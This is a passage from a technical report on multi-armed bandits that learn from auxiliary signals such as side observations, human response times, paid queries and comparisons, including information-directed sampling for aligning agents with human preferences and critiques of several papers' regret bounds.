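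Overlapping links can help much more than you would expect from counting separate groups. If each pair of K options is linked at random with some fixed probability, α grows only like ln K, but the number of fully linked groups needed to cover the options grows at least like K/ln K. Mannor and Shamir simulated 300 options over 30,000 rounds, where one option paid off with probability 3/4 and the rest with probability 1/2. When 5% of pairs were linked, an algorithm that ignored the side observations did about as well as two that used them. With more links, both algorithms that used them did better than the one that didn't, and at intermediate densities the algorithm designed for overlapping links clearly beat the one that relied on separate groups.

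Which options provide the information also matters. If one option reveals every reward and the others reveal only their own, α is still K − 1, and Mannor and Shamir conclude that the revealing option is practically no help. An adversary can give that option zero reward, so choosing it to see the other rewards earns nothing that round. For eight options, their lower bound applies only from about 128,000 rounds onwards. The bound also covers the worst case, whereas a wrong suggestion in the running example loses only 0.10 on average, and an occasional look at the other rewards could easily be worth that loss.

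### Signals that keep regret from growing

The information-ratio bound always grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but some signals keep the actual regret below a fixed limit. Wang and colleagues identified when this happens in problems with two options, where the learner sees a side observation before each choice. They count the rounds in which the learner picks the worse option. Without side observations, this count must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for any rule that performs reasonably well on every problem.

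If the distribution of the side observation depends directly on the unknown parameters, the number of times the learner picks the worse option stays bounded, however long it continues. The learner can find out which option is better without trying the worse one, so exploring adds no regret. The hint in the running example is such a signal. An assistant that ignored the responses and always suggested the option the hints had named most often would choose wrongly after n hints with probability at most 3.5 × 0.9946ⁿ. Its total regret would be at most about 39 over any horizon. The bound from the information ratio is 114 at 10,000 rounds and 361 at 100,000, so it becomes a worse guide to such a signal's effect as the horizon grows.

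The count can also stay bounded when the observation changes which option is better, even if it contains no information about the parameters. For example, the time of day does not reveal the person's tastes, but if one restaurant is better at lunchtime and the other in the evening, a learner that always follows its best estimate will keep visiting both and gathering evidence about each.

The benefit is smaller if the same option is better whatever the side observation. The number of trials of the worse option still grows logarithmically, but the learner can save those trials for the rounds when they are most informative. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the mean reward is θx, where x is a side observation equal to 1, 2 or 3, and the noise always has the same variance. A trial at x = 3 is nine times as informative as one at x = 1, so a learner that waits for x = 3 needs fewer trials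 of the worse option. Wang and colleagues also show that a single algorithm achieves the best result in either situation, without knowing in advance whether the better option will change with the side observation, if there are finitely many possible parameter values and a further technical condition holds.

### Response times

Response time is a natural auxiliary channel for preferences, because it requires no extra effort from the person. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which a person choosing between two options accumulates evidence until there is enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate u, the difference in utility between the options, with random fluctuations on top. The person picks one option when the evidence reaches a, and the other when it reaches −a.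 A cautious person has a higher a. The model gives

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au)),

E[decision time] = (a/u) tanh(au).

The first formula is the logistic choice model with slope 2a. According to the second, people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The full response time also includes a delay for taking in the question, which Li and colleagues assume is constant and known.

In this model the decision time depends on the size of u but not on its sign. If the learner initially has no idea which option the person prefers, the time alone carries no information about that, but it helps the learner judge how reliable the choice is. Suppose a = 1 and the size of u is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2. People then choose their preferred option 60% or 98% of the time, respectively, and take 0.99 or 0.48 units of time on average. The choice alone carries 0.18 nats of information about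 which option is better. If the time revealed the strength of the preference perfectly, it would add another 0.13 nats. Real decision times add less because they vary a lot when the same question is repeated.

Decision times are much more useful for estimating how strong a preference is. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown number. With many observations, the variance of the best estimate is 1 divided by their total Fisher information. In the diffusion model, a choice alone provides a²(1 − tanh²(au)) of Fisher information about u, while a choice and its decision time together provide an amount equal to the expected decision time. For a = 1, the values are as follows.

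| Size of u | Choice alone | Choice and time | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.48 | 6.8 times |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.33 | 34 times |

Response time adds almost no information when a person is nearly indifferent. When a preference is strong, most of the information comes from the response time, because the choice is so predictable that it hardly helps distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one.

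This matters if the learner compares every option with the same alternative. Suppose it offers snacks one at a time against a fixed snack, and has to determine whether a person's utility for a new snack is higher by 2 or by 3. She chooses the new snack 98.2% of the time if the difference is 2 and 99.8% of the time if it is 3. If the true difference is 2, each choice provides on average 0.020 nats of evidence for 2 over 3, and each choice with its decision time provides 0.241 nats. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 227 choices without times and 19 with them. If the learner could ask her to choose between two snacks she likes almost equally, the times would hardly help.

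Li and colleagues use the model to estimate u/a by dividing the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, by the average decision time. A linear regression across many pairs then gives the weights on the options' features. Their bound on the estimator's variance depends on the shortest expected decision time among the pairs asked about, so one very easy question weakens the guarantee for the whole set.

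The experiments tested the method on models fitted to three data sets of real choices and response times. In one, 42 people chose between food gambles, and in another, 31 people compared 17 snacks with a reference snack. For each person, a simulated learner had a fixed amount of interaction time before it had to recommend the best option. Adding decision times consistently reduced the share of wrong recommendations in all three data sets. Treating the whole response time as decision time made little difference.

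Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, address a setting closer to the training of large generative models, where the learner doesn't choose the questions and may see each pair only once. The average time for a pair is then unavailable, and the learner has to predict it. Errors in that prediction would normally carry over into the estimated rewards. Their method minimises the average of

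( Y − (T − t(X))·r₀(X) − r(X)·t(X) )²,

where Y is the choice, T the decision time, X the pair of options, t(X) the predicted time, r₀(X) a rough first estimate of the difference in reward and r(X) the estimate being fitted. The middle term cancels the first-order effect of errors in both t and r₀, so small errors in the predictions have only a very small effect on the result.

For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially when also using decision times. Their guarantee depends on an average over pairs, unlike that of Li and colleagues, so one easy question weakens it only a little. In simulations with linear rewards, neural networks and about 500,000 text-to-image examples, their method had lower error than learning from choices alone. For the neural networks and images,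 it also made better choices on new pairs.

Both studies simulated their test responses with the same diffusion model that their estimators assume, so the results show how much response times can help when the model is right. But real people may be distracted or answer carelessly. Li and colleagues warn that this may make response times from crowdsourced workers unreliable, and suggest using eye tracking to identify lapses of attention.

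The results also do not translate directly into a lower information ratio. Li and colleagues measure the quality of a final recommendation, and Sawarni and colleagues measure regret on new pairs after training, so neither study counts the reward lost during learning. To get a regret bound, an analyst would have to calculate I(A*;Z|Y) from the diffusion model at every posterior. The gain would be large when the learner has to rank options that the person strongly prefers to the alternative, and close to zero when she finds the two options almost equally good.

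## A signal that must be paid for

The assistant can observe the response time of every response without giving anything up. To learn more, it may have to give something up, for instance by asking a question in a round when it could have made a suggestion. Thompson sampling never makes this trade, but information-directed sampling (IDS) can, because it weighs an action's expected regret against the information the action would provide.

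### How IDS chooses

Let Δ(a) be the expected regret of action a under the learner's current beliefs, and g(a) the information that a would provide about A*. If the learner picks each action with probability π(a), its information ratio for the round is

Γ(π) = ( Σₐ π(a)Δ(a) )² / Σₐ π(a)g(a).

In each round, IDS minimises this ratio over π and draws its action from the result.

The minimisation is easy because the ratio is a convex function of π, so any local minimum is also the global one. To see why, take two policies with average regrets x₁ and x₂ and average gains y₁ and y₂, and follow the first with probability w and the second otherwise. Regret and gain both mix in proportion, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

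( wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ )² / ( wy₁ + (1 − w)y₂ ) ≤ w·x₁²/y₁ + (1 − w)·x₂²/y₂.

The ratio of the mixture is therefore never above the weighted average of the two ratios, which is what convexity means.

The learner also never needs to mix more than two actions. Plot each action as a point, with its regret on the horizontal axis and its information on the vertical axis. The possible mixtures fill a polygon whose corners are actions. At any given regret, more information lowers the ratio, so the best mixture lies on the polygon's upper edge, and every point on an edge is a mixture of the two corners at its ends. If action 2 has both more regret and more information than action 1, setting the derivative to zero gives the best probability of choosing action 2:

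q = Δ₁/(Δ₂ − Δ₁) − 2g₁/(g₂ − g₁),

rounded to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

Suppose the eight-option assistant can use its first round to ask which half of the menu holds the favourite. The person answers correctly but receives no suggestion in that round, so asking loses the 0.55 that the favourite would have earned. The formula gives q = 0.189 − 0.006 = 0.18.

| First-round choice | Expected regret | Information about the favourite | Ratio |
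|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an option | 0.0875 | 0.0022 nats | 3.5 |
| Ask about the halves | 0.55 | 0.693 nats | 0.44 |
| Ask with probability 0.18, otherwise suggest | 0.172 | 0.129 nats | 0.23 |

The mixture has a lower ratio than either pure choice.

IDS doesn't need to randomise in the earlier example, where an extra action is never optimal but reveals the best one. In Russo and Van Roy's version, one of K actions, each equally likely to be the good one, gives a reward of 1. The others give nothing, and the extra action gives 1/(2j) when the good action is number j. With K = 8, an ordinary action has an expected regret of 0.875 and provides 0.38 nats of information about which action is best, while the extra action has an expected regret of 0.83 and provides all 2.08 nats. IDS takes the extra action once and then always chooses the best one. Thompson sampling has an expected total regret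 of 3.5. With 1,000 actions, the expected total regret is just under 1 for IDS and 499.5 for Thompson sampling.

### The alignment bandit

In the running example, the learner observes its reward because it sees whether the person accepts. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study a harder case, which they call a bandit alignment problem. The learner never observes a reward, and it knows neither what its actions do nor what the person wants. An earlier framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, instead assumes that the human and the robot both know how the environment works.

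Their main example has N arms. Pulling arm a produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability φₐ, and outcome 0 otherwise. The person values outcome 1 from that arm at θₐ and outcome 0 at 1 − θₐ, and the reward is the value of whichever outcome occurs. The learner can also ask the person about an arm. The answer is "yes" with probability θₐ, and each question has a reward of −1. All the φₐ and θₐ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The mean reward of an arm is

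φₐθₐ + (1 − φₐ)(1 − θₐ),

which is high when the arm usually produces what the person likes. If φₐ is 0.9, the mean is 0.74 when θₐ is 0.8 and only 0.26 when θₐ is 0.2.

Thompson sampling never selects a question, because a question has a reward of −1 and every arm has a reward of at least 0. It therefore learns nothing about θ. Under its posterior, the person remains equally likely to prefer either outcome, so every arm has an expected reward of one half, however accurately it estimates φ. With 16 arms, the best one has a mean reward of about 0.80 on average, so Thompson sampling loses about 0.30 in every round.

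Jeon and Van Roy reach the same conclusion by stating that Thompson sampling keeps choosing among the arms uniformly at random. That holds for two arms but not for more. Suppose one of three arms produces its outcomes like a fair coin and each of the other two always produces its own fixed outcome. The coin-like arm is best only if the person dislikes both fixed outcomes, which has probability 1/4 rather than 1/3. Thompson sampling gradually shifts towards arms with predictable outcomes, but this doesn't help, because without querying the person it has no information about which of those arms are good.

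A designer might instead let the learner explore for a fixed number of rounds and then exploit what it found. Jeon and Van Roy compare this to current practice with language models, where developers collect human feedback before deployment and then use it without exploring further. They prove that regret under this scheme grows at least in proportion to the horizon. However long the learner explores, it has some chance of settling on the wrong arm. Because it asks no more questions after that, it may keep choosing that arm for the rest of the horizon.

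The proof keeps the length of exploration fixed as the horizon T grows. A designer who knows T can make exploration longer when T is larger, for example by using a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), and regret then grows more slowly than T. A learner that asks one question every 100 rounds loses at least 0.01 per round on average, so its regret still grows at least in proportion to T, and a good learner must therefore keep asking but less and less often.

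### IDS in the alignment bandit

A* is an unsuitable learning target for IDS here because every action would have an infinite information ratio in the first round. From a single outcome, the learner can tell which way an arm leans, but not whether the person likes that direction. A single answer has the opposite problem. By symmetry, each alone carries zero information about which arm is best, although an outcome and an answer about the same arm carry some together. Jeon and Van Roy use information about θ and φ instead.

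With this target, a first pull and a first question each provide 0.193 nats. The question has an expected regret of about 1.80, compared with 0.30 for the pull, so IDS begins by pulling arms. According to the two-action formula, it may start asking questions once another pull of any arm would provide less than about 0.018 nats. Reaching that point takes roughly 25 pulls of each arm, or about 400 rounds with 16 arms.

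To bound the regret of IDS, Jeon and Van Roy compare it with a simpler policy that picks an arm by Thompson sampling, then asks about that arm with probability ε and pulls it otherwise. IDS minimises the ratio, so its ratio is never higher than this policy's would be under the same beliefs. Let |A| be the number of actions, counting both arms and questions. For ε up to one half, the expected ratios over T rounds add up to at most

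|A|T/ε + 32ε²T².

The first term falls as ε rises, because the learner finds out more about the person, while the second rises because it asks more questions. The information about θ and φ has no fixed ceiling, since both are continuous, but T rounds can provide at most |A| ln(4T) nats. Regret is at most the square root of the product of these two totals. With ε = √(|A|/T), this gives

BR(T) ≤ √(33 ln 4T) × |A|^(3/4) × T^(3/4).

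The bound shows that average regret per round falls towards zero, but it is far too loose to estimate the loss. For 16 arms, |A| is 32, and the bound over a million rounds is about 9.5 million, although no policy can lose more than 2 million in that time. The bound drops below the loss from Thompson sampling only after about four trillion rounds.

Setting ε = (|A|/T)^(1/3) improves the bound. Both terms then grow as T^(4/3), and the same argument gives √(33 ln 4T) × |A|^(5/6) × T^(2/3) once T is at least 8|A|. This bound drops below the loss from Thompson sampling after about 4.5 billion rounds.

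Actual regret seems to grow even more slowly. Jeon and Van Roy simulated ten random problems with 16 arms and compared IDS with two other learners. One explored for 3,200 rounds, trying each arm and each question 100 times, and the other explored for 16,000 rounds, trying each 500 times. Exploration alone adds about 3,400 to the first learner's regret and 16,900 to the second's, because half of those rounds are questions. Even so, these learners often failed to identify the best arm, and their regret kept growing linearly, while that of IDS grew roughly as √T.

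Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true rate is of order √(|A|T), as in an ordinary bandit, but leave the proof open. The simulation supports the √T part, but it can't test how regret depends on the number of actions because it used only one problem size.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts IDS to this kind of feedback. In each of T episodes, the learner takes a sequence of L actions, and each action can change the situation it faces next. A fixed baseline policy produces a second sequence, and a person says which they prefer. The probability that they prefer the learner's sequence is a logistic function of the difference in total reward, an assumption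 known as the Bradley–Terry model.

Their version of IDS replaces the ratio with a sum. The learner picks the policy that maximises

expected reward + (λ/2) × information gained.

The factor λ/2 is the amount of reward the learner will give up for one nat of information. In the eight-option example, the same method sets λ = √(ΓT/H(A*)), which is 139 when Γ is 4 and T is 10,000. The assistant would give up about 69 acceptances per nat, or 48 per bit.

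The learning target is a simplified version of the environment, built much like the cells used earlier for the colour of a lamp. Qi and colleagues group possible environments so that replacing one with another in its group changes the value of its best policy by at most ε. The target is the average environment in the group that contains the true one. If there are K(ε) groups, the regret bound is

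BR(T) ≤ v√( T L ln K(ε) ) + εT + T₀.

v measures how much value can vary between situations, and is at most L + 1. With S situations and A actions, the bound is of order L²√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. T₀ is a fixed number of episodes, but the proof doesn't show how to calculate it, so we can't use the bound to calculate a figure for any particular horizon.

The proof also assumes that a finite number of groups is enough at any tolerance, that all nonzero probabilities lie between fixed positive limits, and that the learner's beliefs eventually settle on the true environment. The last assumption is demanding because adding the same amount to every reward at a given step leaves all comparisons unchanged, so comparisons can never distinguish the original rewards from the shifted ones. The model class must rule out such duplicates in advance.

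The proof also appears to have a gap. The information term in the algorithm includes the numerical rewards, which the learner never sees. The proof bounds the total information over all episodes by ln K(ε), as if those rewards were part of the learner's history. Because they aren't, the sum can count the same information again in every episode.

The eight-option example shows how large the error could be. If the assistant never saw the person's responses, each one would still count as 0.0022 nats. Over 10,000 rounds this would add up to 22 nats, although there are only 2.08 nats to learn. The bound therefore needs a repaired proof before anyone relies on it.

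Qi and colleagues also propose an algorithm that needs less computation. It adds a bonus to the reward wherever the learner is uncertain about the environment, so that standard training methods can find the policy. Its information term leaves out what the person's answer would reveal, so it can't be used to measure what that answer is worth. Neither algorithm includes a penalty for requesting comparisons, and the regret bound doesn't count any reward lost by running the baseline policy. The paper has no experiments.

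### Paying to consult a larger model

In an experiment by Shufaro and colleagues, a program answered 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. It earned 1 point for each correct answer. For each question, it could use a small language model's answer with no deduction, or use a larger model's answer and lose 0.1 points. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random sets of questions.

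The program used the small model's probabilities for the four options to determine whether to consult the larger model. It calculated the divergence between these probabilities and a uniform distribution, which is 0 bits if all four options are equally likely and 2 bits if one option has all the probability. Shufaro and colleagues write that the program consults the larger model when the divergence is above a threshold. Read literally, that means consulting it when the small model is already confident. The results would make more sense if the program consulted the larger model when the divergence was below the threshold.

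They set the threshold so that the program consulted the larger model as often as a baseline that chose at random. The table gives the average regret over 200 questions, with Gemma 2B as the small model and Mixtral 8x7B as the large one.

| Share of questions sent to the large model | Information rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 44.5 |
| 70% | 32 | 35.6 |
| 90% | 26 | 27 |

The rule's lead falls from 6.5 to 1 as the two methods consult the large model more often, although the paper describes the lead as growing. The lead should shrink, because the methods are identical when they send every question to the large model.

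Always paying had a regret of 22, lower than either method, while never paying had a regret of 67. The difference of 45 over 200 questions is a gain of 0.225 per question after the fee. Adding the fee back, the large model's answer was worth about 0.325 on average, so always paying would beat never paying at any price below that. With Mistral 7B as the small model, the value is about 0.31.

The information rule was only moderately good at identifying questions that didn't need the large model. When it sent half of the questions to the large model, it lost 16 more than always paying for the large model. The 100 questions it did not send would therefore have gained 0.26 each from the large model, not far below the average of 0.325.

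In this experiment, each consultation helps with only one question, so its value doesn't depend on how many questions remain. Information about a person's preferences is different, because the learner can use it in every later round.

### The break-even price

Let L(n) be the lowest Bayesian regret the learner can achieve over the n rounds that remain, given its current beliefs. The break-even price of one reading of a signal is

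p(n) = L(n) − E[ L(n) after the reading ].

This is the value of the channel with n in place of T. A reading is worth buying on its own if it costs less than p(n) in units of reward.

Calculating L(n) is usually infeasible, but there is a simple upper limit when a reading reveals exactly what a suggestion would have revealed. Suppose the assistant can ask, "Would you accept option 1?" without using up a round, and the answer is as reliable as a real response. With n + 1 rounds left, it could get the same evidence by suggesting option 1, losing Δ(1) on average, and then acting optimally. This plan can't do better than the best plan for n + 1 rounds:

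L(n + 1) ≤ Δ(1) + E[ L(n) after the answer ].

Extra rounds can't reduce total regret, so L(n) ≤ L(n + 1), and therefore p(n) ≤ Δ(1). This means a survey answer is worth no more than the regret from learning the same thing by making the suggestion. For the eight-option assistant, this limit is initially 0.0875 acceptances per answer, however many rounds remain.

With only two options, we can calculate the price exactly for the hint with 55% accuracy, which puts the assistant one round ahead. The assistant skips the expected loss of the current round and instead faces the loss it would have had n rounds later:

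p(n) = (expected regret now) − (expected regret n rounds from now).

The next table compares this price with the reduction in the information-ratio bound, starting from equal beliefs about the two options.

| Rounds remaining | Exact break-even price | Reduction in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.301 |

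The exact price rises with the horizon and then levels off, because the assistant would eventually have identified the favourite without the signal. The reduction in the bound keeps growing as √n. As an estimate of the price, it is slightly too low for short horizons, but at 10,000 rounds it is six times too high, and a buyer who relied on it would greatly overpay.

For any small reading that carries I nats, the bound gives an approximate price of

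½ · I · √( Γn / H(A*) ).

This formula multiplies the reading's information by the exchange rate λ/2, with n in place of T. For the eight-option assistant, the rate per nat falls from 69 with 10,000 rounds left to 35 with 2,500 left and 7 with 100 left. At 10,000 rounds, the formula gives the answer about option 1 a value of 0.15, above the limit of 0.0875. The value exceeds that limit whenever more than about 3,300 rounds remain.

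The formula also gives the wrong answer about when to stop buying hints. As the assistant becomes more certain, H(A*) falls and the formula's value per nat rises without limit. In the two-option case with a long horizon, a hint is actually worth 0.1 times the probability that the current best guess is wrong, so its value falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.01 once the assistant is 90% sure. Its value per nat also falls, from 10 to about 5.6. If hints cost 0.02 each, buying another stops being worthwhile when the assistant is 80% sure.

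If the assistant must commit to buying a reading every round, it can afford to pay less per reading as the horizon grows. In the two-option example, no signal can save more than 5.00 in total, so a subscription is worth at most about 0.005 per reading over 1,000 rounds and 0.0005 over 10,000.

IDS ignores the horizon because its ratio depends only on current beliefs. In the earlier example, it asks about the halves with probability 0.18 both when 10,000 rounds remain and when only one does, even though an answer in the last round is worthless. Asking instead of suggesting gives up 0.4625 acceptances. For an assistant that otherwise chooses at random, the answer adds 0.0125 acceptances in each later round, so asking is worthwhile only if more than 37 rounds follow.

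## Checking the number with lower bounds and simulation

The fall in the regret bound is easy to calculate, but it can be far from what the signal is worth. Let BR₀ be the lowest regret that any policy can reach without Z, and BR₁ the lowest with it, so that V(Z) = BR₀ − BR₁. If U₀ and U₁ are upper bounds on these two quantities, then

U₀ − U₁ = V(Z) + (U₀ − BR₀) − (U₁ − BR₁).

The fall in the bound equals the value of the signal plus the fall in the bound's slack, and the slack can change much more than the regret. In the two-option example, a signal that is right 99% of the time lowers the bound by 59 but lowers the lowest possible regret by only 4.67, and the other 54 is a fall in slack.

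### The two-sided bracket

The exact difference between BR₀ and BR₁ is usually infeasible to compute. To bound it, we need a lower bound on one term and an upper bound on the other. If L₀ and L₁ are lower bounds on BR₀ and BR₁, then

L₀ − U₁ ≤ V(Z) ≤ U₀ − L₁.

V(Z) cannot be negative, so a negative left-hand side can be replaced by zero. The bracket then does not show that the signal has any value.

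General-purpose bounds make this a demanding test. For some prior, every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20, a result that *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* takes from the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). Let H′ be the average entropy of A* that remains after a signal received before learning. The upper bound with the signal, which *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) also derives, is then √(½KH′T). The bracket proves a positive value only if

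√(½KH′T) < √(KT)/20.

K and T cancel, leaving H′ < 2/400 = 0.005 nats (0.007 bits).

With eight equally likely options, the signal would have to remove 99.8% of the initial 2.08 nats of uncertainty. A questionnaire that names one option, with its errors spread evenly over the others, would have to be wrong less than about once in 2,100 times. Under the same prior, the bounds place the value of even a perfect signal over 10,000 rounds only between 14 and 288.

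Bounds that "match" in the theoretical sense can be much further apart than this. The same paper proves that Thompson sampling's regret is at most 14√(KT) for every prior. This upper bound has the same dependence on K and T as the lower bound but is 280 times as large.

Some results leave the constants unspecified, so they don't give a numerical range. For their chemotherapy example, Shufaro, Benor and Mannor place the regret over 12 treatment cycles between 7.77c and 11.20C, where c and C are unknown constants. If c were 1/20 and C were 1/√2, as in the bounds above, the range would be 0.39 to 7.9. They acknowledge that a saving of one cycle is too small for their bounds to detect. They use the lower bound to rule out models that carry too little information for a target saving, but a model that passes this test may still save nothing.

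### Why both bounds need the same prior

The bound √(KT)/20 holds for *some* prior, not necessarily the analyst's. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) describes the standard hard case, in which one unknown option beats the rest by an amount proportional to √(K/T). Finding an option with a lead of ε takes roughly K/ε² rounds, which is about T for a lead of this size. The case is hard because a larger lead would be found sooner and a smaller one would add less regret. For eight options and 10,000 rounds, √(K/T) is about 0.03, compared with a lead of 0.10 in the running example.

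In the hard case, the best option's lead shrinks as the horizon grows, but the person's preferences in the running example stay the same. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* proves that a version of Thompson sampling keeps regret below a fixed limit over any horizon if the learner knows the best option's mean reward and a minimum for its lead. For the running example, that limit is about 5,600.

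A greedy assistant gives a much lower limit. Suppose it always suggests the option most likely to be the favourite, which is the one with the highest score of acceptances minus rejections, and breaks ties in menu order. We can calculate its regret by hand:

- The score of an option that is not the favourite falls by 0.1 per suggestion on average, so it takes 10 suggestions on average to fall by one point.
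- The favourite's score tends to rise. From any level, the chance that it ever falls one point below that level is 0.45/0.55 = 9/11, so its lowest score is −4.5 on average.
- Each of the other seven options has to fall as far as the favourite's lowest score, and one point further if it comes earlier in the menu. That makes 7 × 4.5 + 3.5 = 35 one-point falls on average.

The greedy assistant therefore makes about 350 wrong suggestions in total and has a regret of 35.0, however many rounds it runs. The best policy's regret is thus at most 35.0. But √(KT)/20 exceeds 35.0 after 61,250 rounds, so it cannot be a lower bound for this prior at horizons longer than that.

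Mixing priors can produce impossible values. Over a million rounds, the lower bound for the hard prior is 141. The greedy assistant in the running example has a regret of 15.0 after a correct report on which half of the menu holds the favourite. Subtracting 15.0 from 141 gives a "guaranteed" value of at least 126, although an assistant without any signal would lose at most 35. The 0.005-nat threshold calculation avoids this mistake because its upper bound holds for every prior, including the hard one, but its conclusion still applies only to the hard prior.

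### Lower bounds from Fano's inequality

In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro and colleagues derive lower bounds from Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess an unknown from limited information. If there are K equally likely candidates and the evidence carries I bits about which is correct, any guess is wrong with probability at least

1 − (I + 1)/log₂K.

With eight candidates and 1 bit of evidence, a guess is wrong at least a third of the time.

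A learner with low regret must usually choose the best action, so its choices amount to good guesses. Shufaro and colleagues consider a set of choices whose mean rewards differ by at least ε, and obtain

BR(T) ≥ ½εT · ( 1 − (I + 1)/log₂K ).

A larger ε makes each mistake worse but also makes the best choice easier to identify, since the information from T rounds can grow in proportion to ε²T. They choose ε so that the learner cannot gather enough information by the end. This argument would give a bound that grows only as √(T log K) if they applied it to the K options alone, so they apply it to a large set of random mixtures of the options, for which the logarithm in the denominator is at least K − 1. The best ε is then of order √(K/T), as in the hard case above, and the regret is of order at least √(KT).

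Their method also recovers the best known rates for some other problems, including reinforcement learning with a finite number of situations and actions. For linear rewards, it gives a rate of √(dT), which they list as not optimal.

We can apply Fano's inequality directly to the running example, keeping its own prior and lead. A slightly sharper form states that the error probability e must satisfy

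−e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e ln(K − 1) ≥ ln K − I,

with I in nats. One response carries at most 0.0050 nats about the favourite, whatever the assistant believes. After 100 responses it has at most 0.50 nats, so its next suggestion is wrong with probability at least 0.46. After 200 responses the minimum is 0.26, and it reaches zero after about 415. Adding up these probabilities gives at least 121 wrong suggestions, or a regret of at least 12.1. The same calculation for four equally likely options gives 6.4.

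Using the greedy assistant's regret as the upper bound now gives us brackets that apply to this prior. The next table shows these brackets over 10,000 rounds for three correct reports received before learning begins. Without a report, the lowest possible regret is between 12.1 and 35.0.

| What the report identifies | Lowest possible regret afterwards | Value of the report | Fall in the information-ratio bound |
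|---|---|---|---|
| The half with the favourite (1 bit) | 6.4 to 15.0 | 0 to 28.6 | 122 |
| The quarter with the favourite (2 bits) | 5.0 | 7.1 to 30.0 | 205 |
| The favourite (3 bits) | 0 | 12.1 to 35.0 | 288 |

In every row, the fall in the information-ratio bound is more than four times the highest possible value. We still can't prove from the bracket that the 1-bit report is worth anything, although the report cuts the greedy assistant's regret by 20.0.

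For more complicated priors, a computer can estimate the lower bound. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2019) considers an imaginary learner that sees future rewards before it acts. The method subtracts penalties from this learner's reward for using foresight, and the penalties are designed to average zero for any learner without it. The imaginary learner can always copy the best real policy, so its average total reward after penalties is at least as high as that policy's.

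To estimate that total, a program draws θ and a table of future rewards from the prior, finds the best sequence of actions for that table after penalties, and averages over many draws. Subtracting the result from the expected reward of always taking A* gives a lower bound on regret for that prior. The simplest penalties give a lower bound of zero, and stricter ones give tighter bounds but need more computation. Ideal penalties would make the bound exact, but specifying them requires knowing the value of the best policy. The method assumes independent options, so it would need adapting for the running example.

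### Information gathered and information needed

Shufaro and colleagues also ask what happens when a learner can gather no more than R bits about the best action over the whole horizon. For the worst prior, they give a lower bound on regret of order

√( KT · log K / R ).

If R is zero, regret grows linearly with T. The paper also gives an upper bound of log K · √(KT/(2R)) on the regret of Thompson sampling. Ignoring constants, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(log K), which is about 1.7 for eight options with the paper's base-2 logarithms.

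The proof of the upper bound has a gap. It divides by the total R where it should divide by the information gained in each round. In the running example, suppose the assistant learns in the first round which half holds the favourite and never receives any other feedback. R is 1 bit, but Thompson sampling keeps choosing at random among four options and loses 750 over 10,000 rounds. This exceeds the claimed bound of 600 (500 with information in nats), which grows only as √T while the regret grows linearly. The argument works if the restricted feedback carries at least a share R/log K of the information in the unrestricted feedback, whatever the learner believes. Without such a condition, the √(log K) gap between the two bounds is not established.

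These bounds have R, the information the learner gathers, in the denominator, so regret falls as R grows. The bounds earlier in the report instead have H(A*) in the numerator, because regret rises with the amount of information the learner needs to identify the best action.

Confusing the two makes a good prior appear to increase regret. An assistant that starts 90% sure of the favourite has an entropy of 0.75 bits instead of 3, and can never gather more than that. This halves a regret bound proportional to √H(A*). Setting R = 0.75 in the other formula appears to double the regret, because that formula describes a worst-case prior under which the learner needs more information than it can get. A questionnaire reduces what remains to be learned, so its effect belongs in the entropy term.

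### The eight-arm simulation

The bandit simulation in *On Bits and Bandits* has the same eight options, acceptance rates and uniform prior as the running example. Shufaro and colleagues ran three algorithms with 200 random seeds: Thompson sampling, APS, and EXP3, which is designed for rewards that an adversary may choose. The algorithms that accumulated information faster had lower regret.

The meaning of "information" in this comparison is less clear. The appendix first describes the estimate as the divergence between an algorithm's choice probabilities and the prior, then as the divergence between the true posterior and the prior. The two are the same for Thompson sampling but not for other algorithms. An assistant that always suggested option 1 would score 3 bits on the first measure without having learned anything. If the comparison used that measure, the result could partly reflect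 how quickly each algorithm settles on one option.

In a second experiment, they ran Thompson sampling under three priors with different entropies, and regret was lower when the entropy was lower. This is consistent with the direction of the entropy bounds. The experiment is also closer than the first to the case of a signal received before learning, because such a signal leaves the learner with a more concentrated prior. But three priors are too few to show whether regret grows linearly with entropy or with its square root. Neither experiment measures what an auxiliary channel is worth, because neither compares the same learner with and without one.

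### Simulating the value

A simulation can make that comparison directly:

1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Draw a table of responses that lists, for each option, how the person would respond the first time the assistant suggests it, the second time, and so on. Draw the readings of Z from the signal model.
3. Run the algorithm on this table without Z, then with Z, using the same random numbers for its own choices.
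4. Record the difference in regret, counting each wrong suggestion as its expected loss of 0.10.
5. Repeat many times with new draws. Report the average difference and its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of repetitions.

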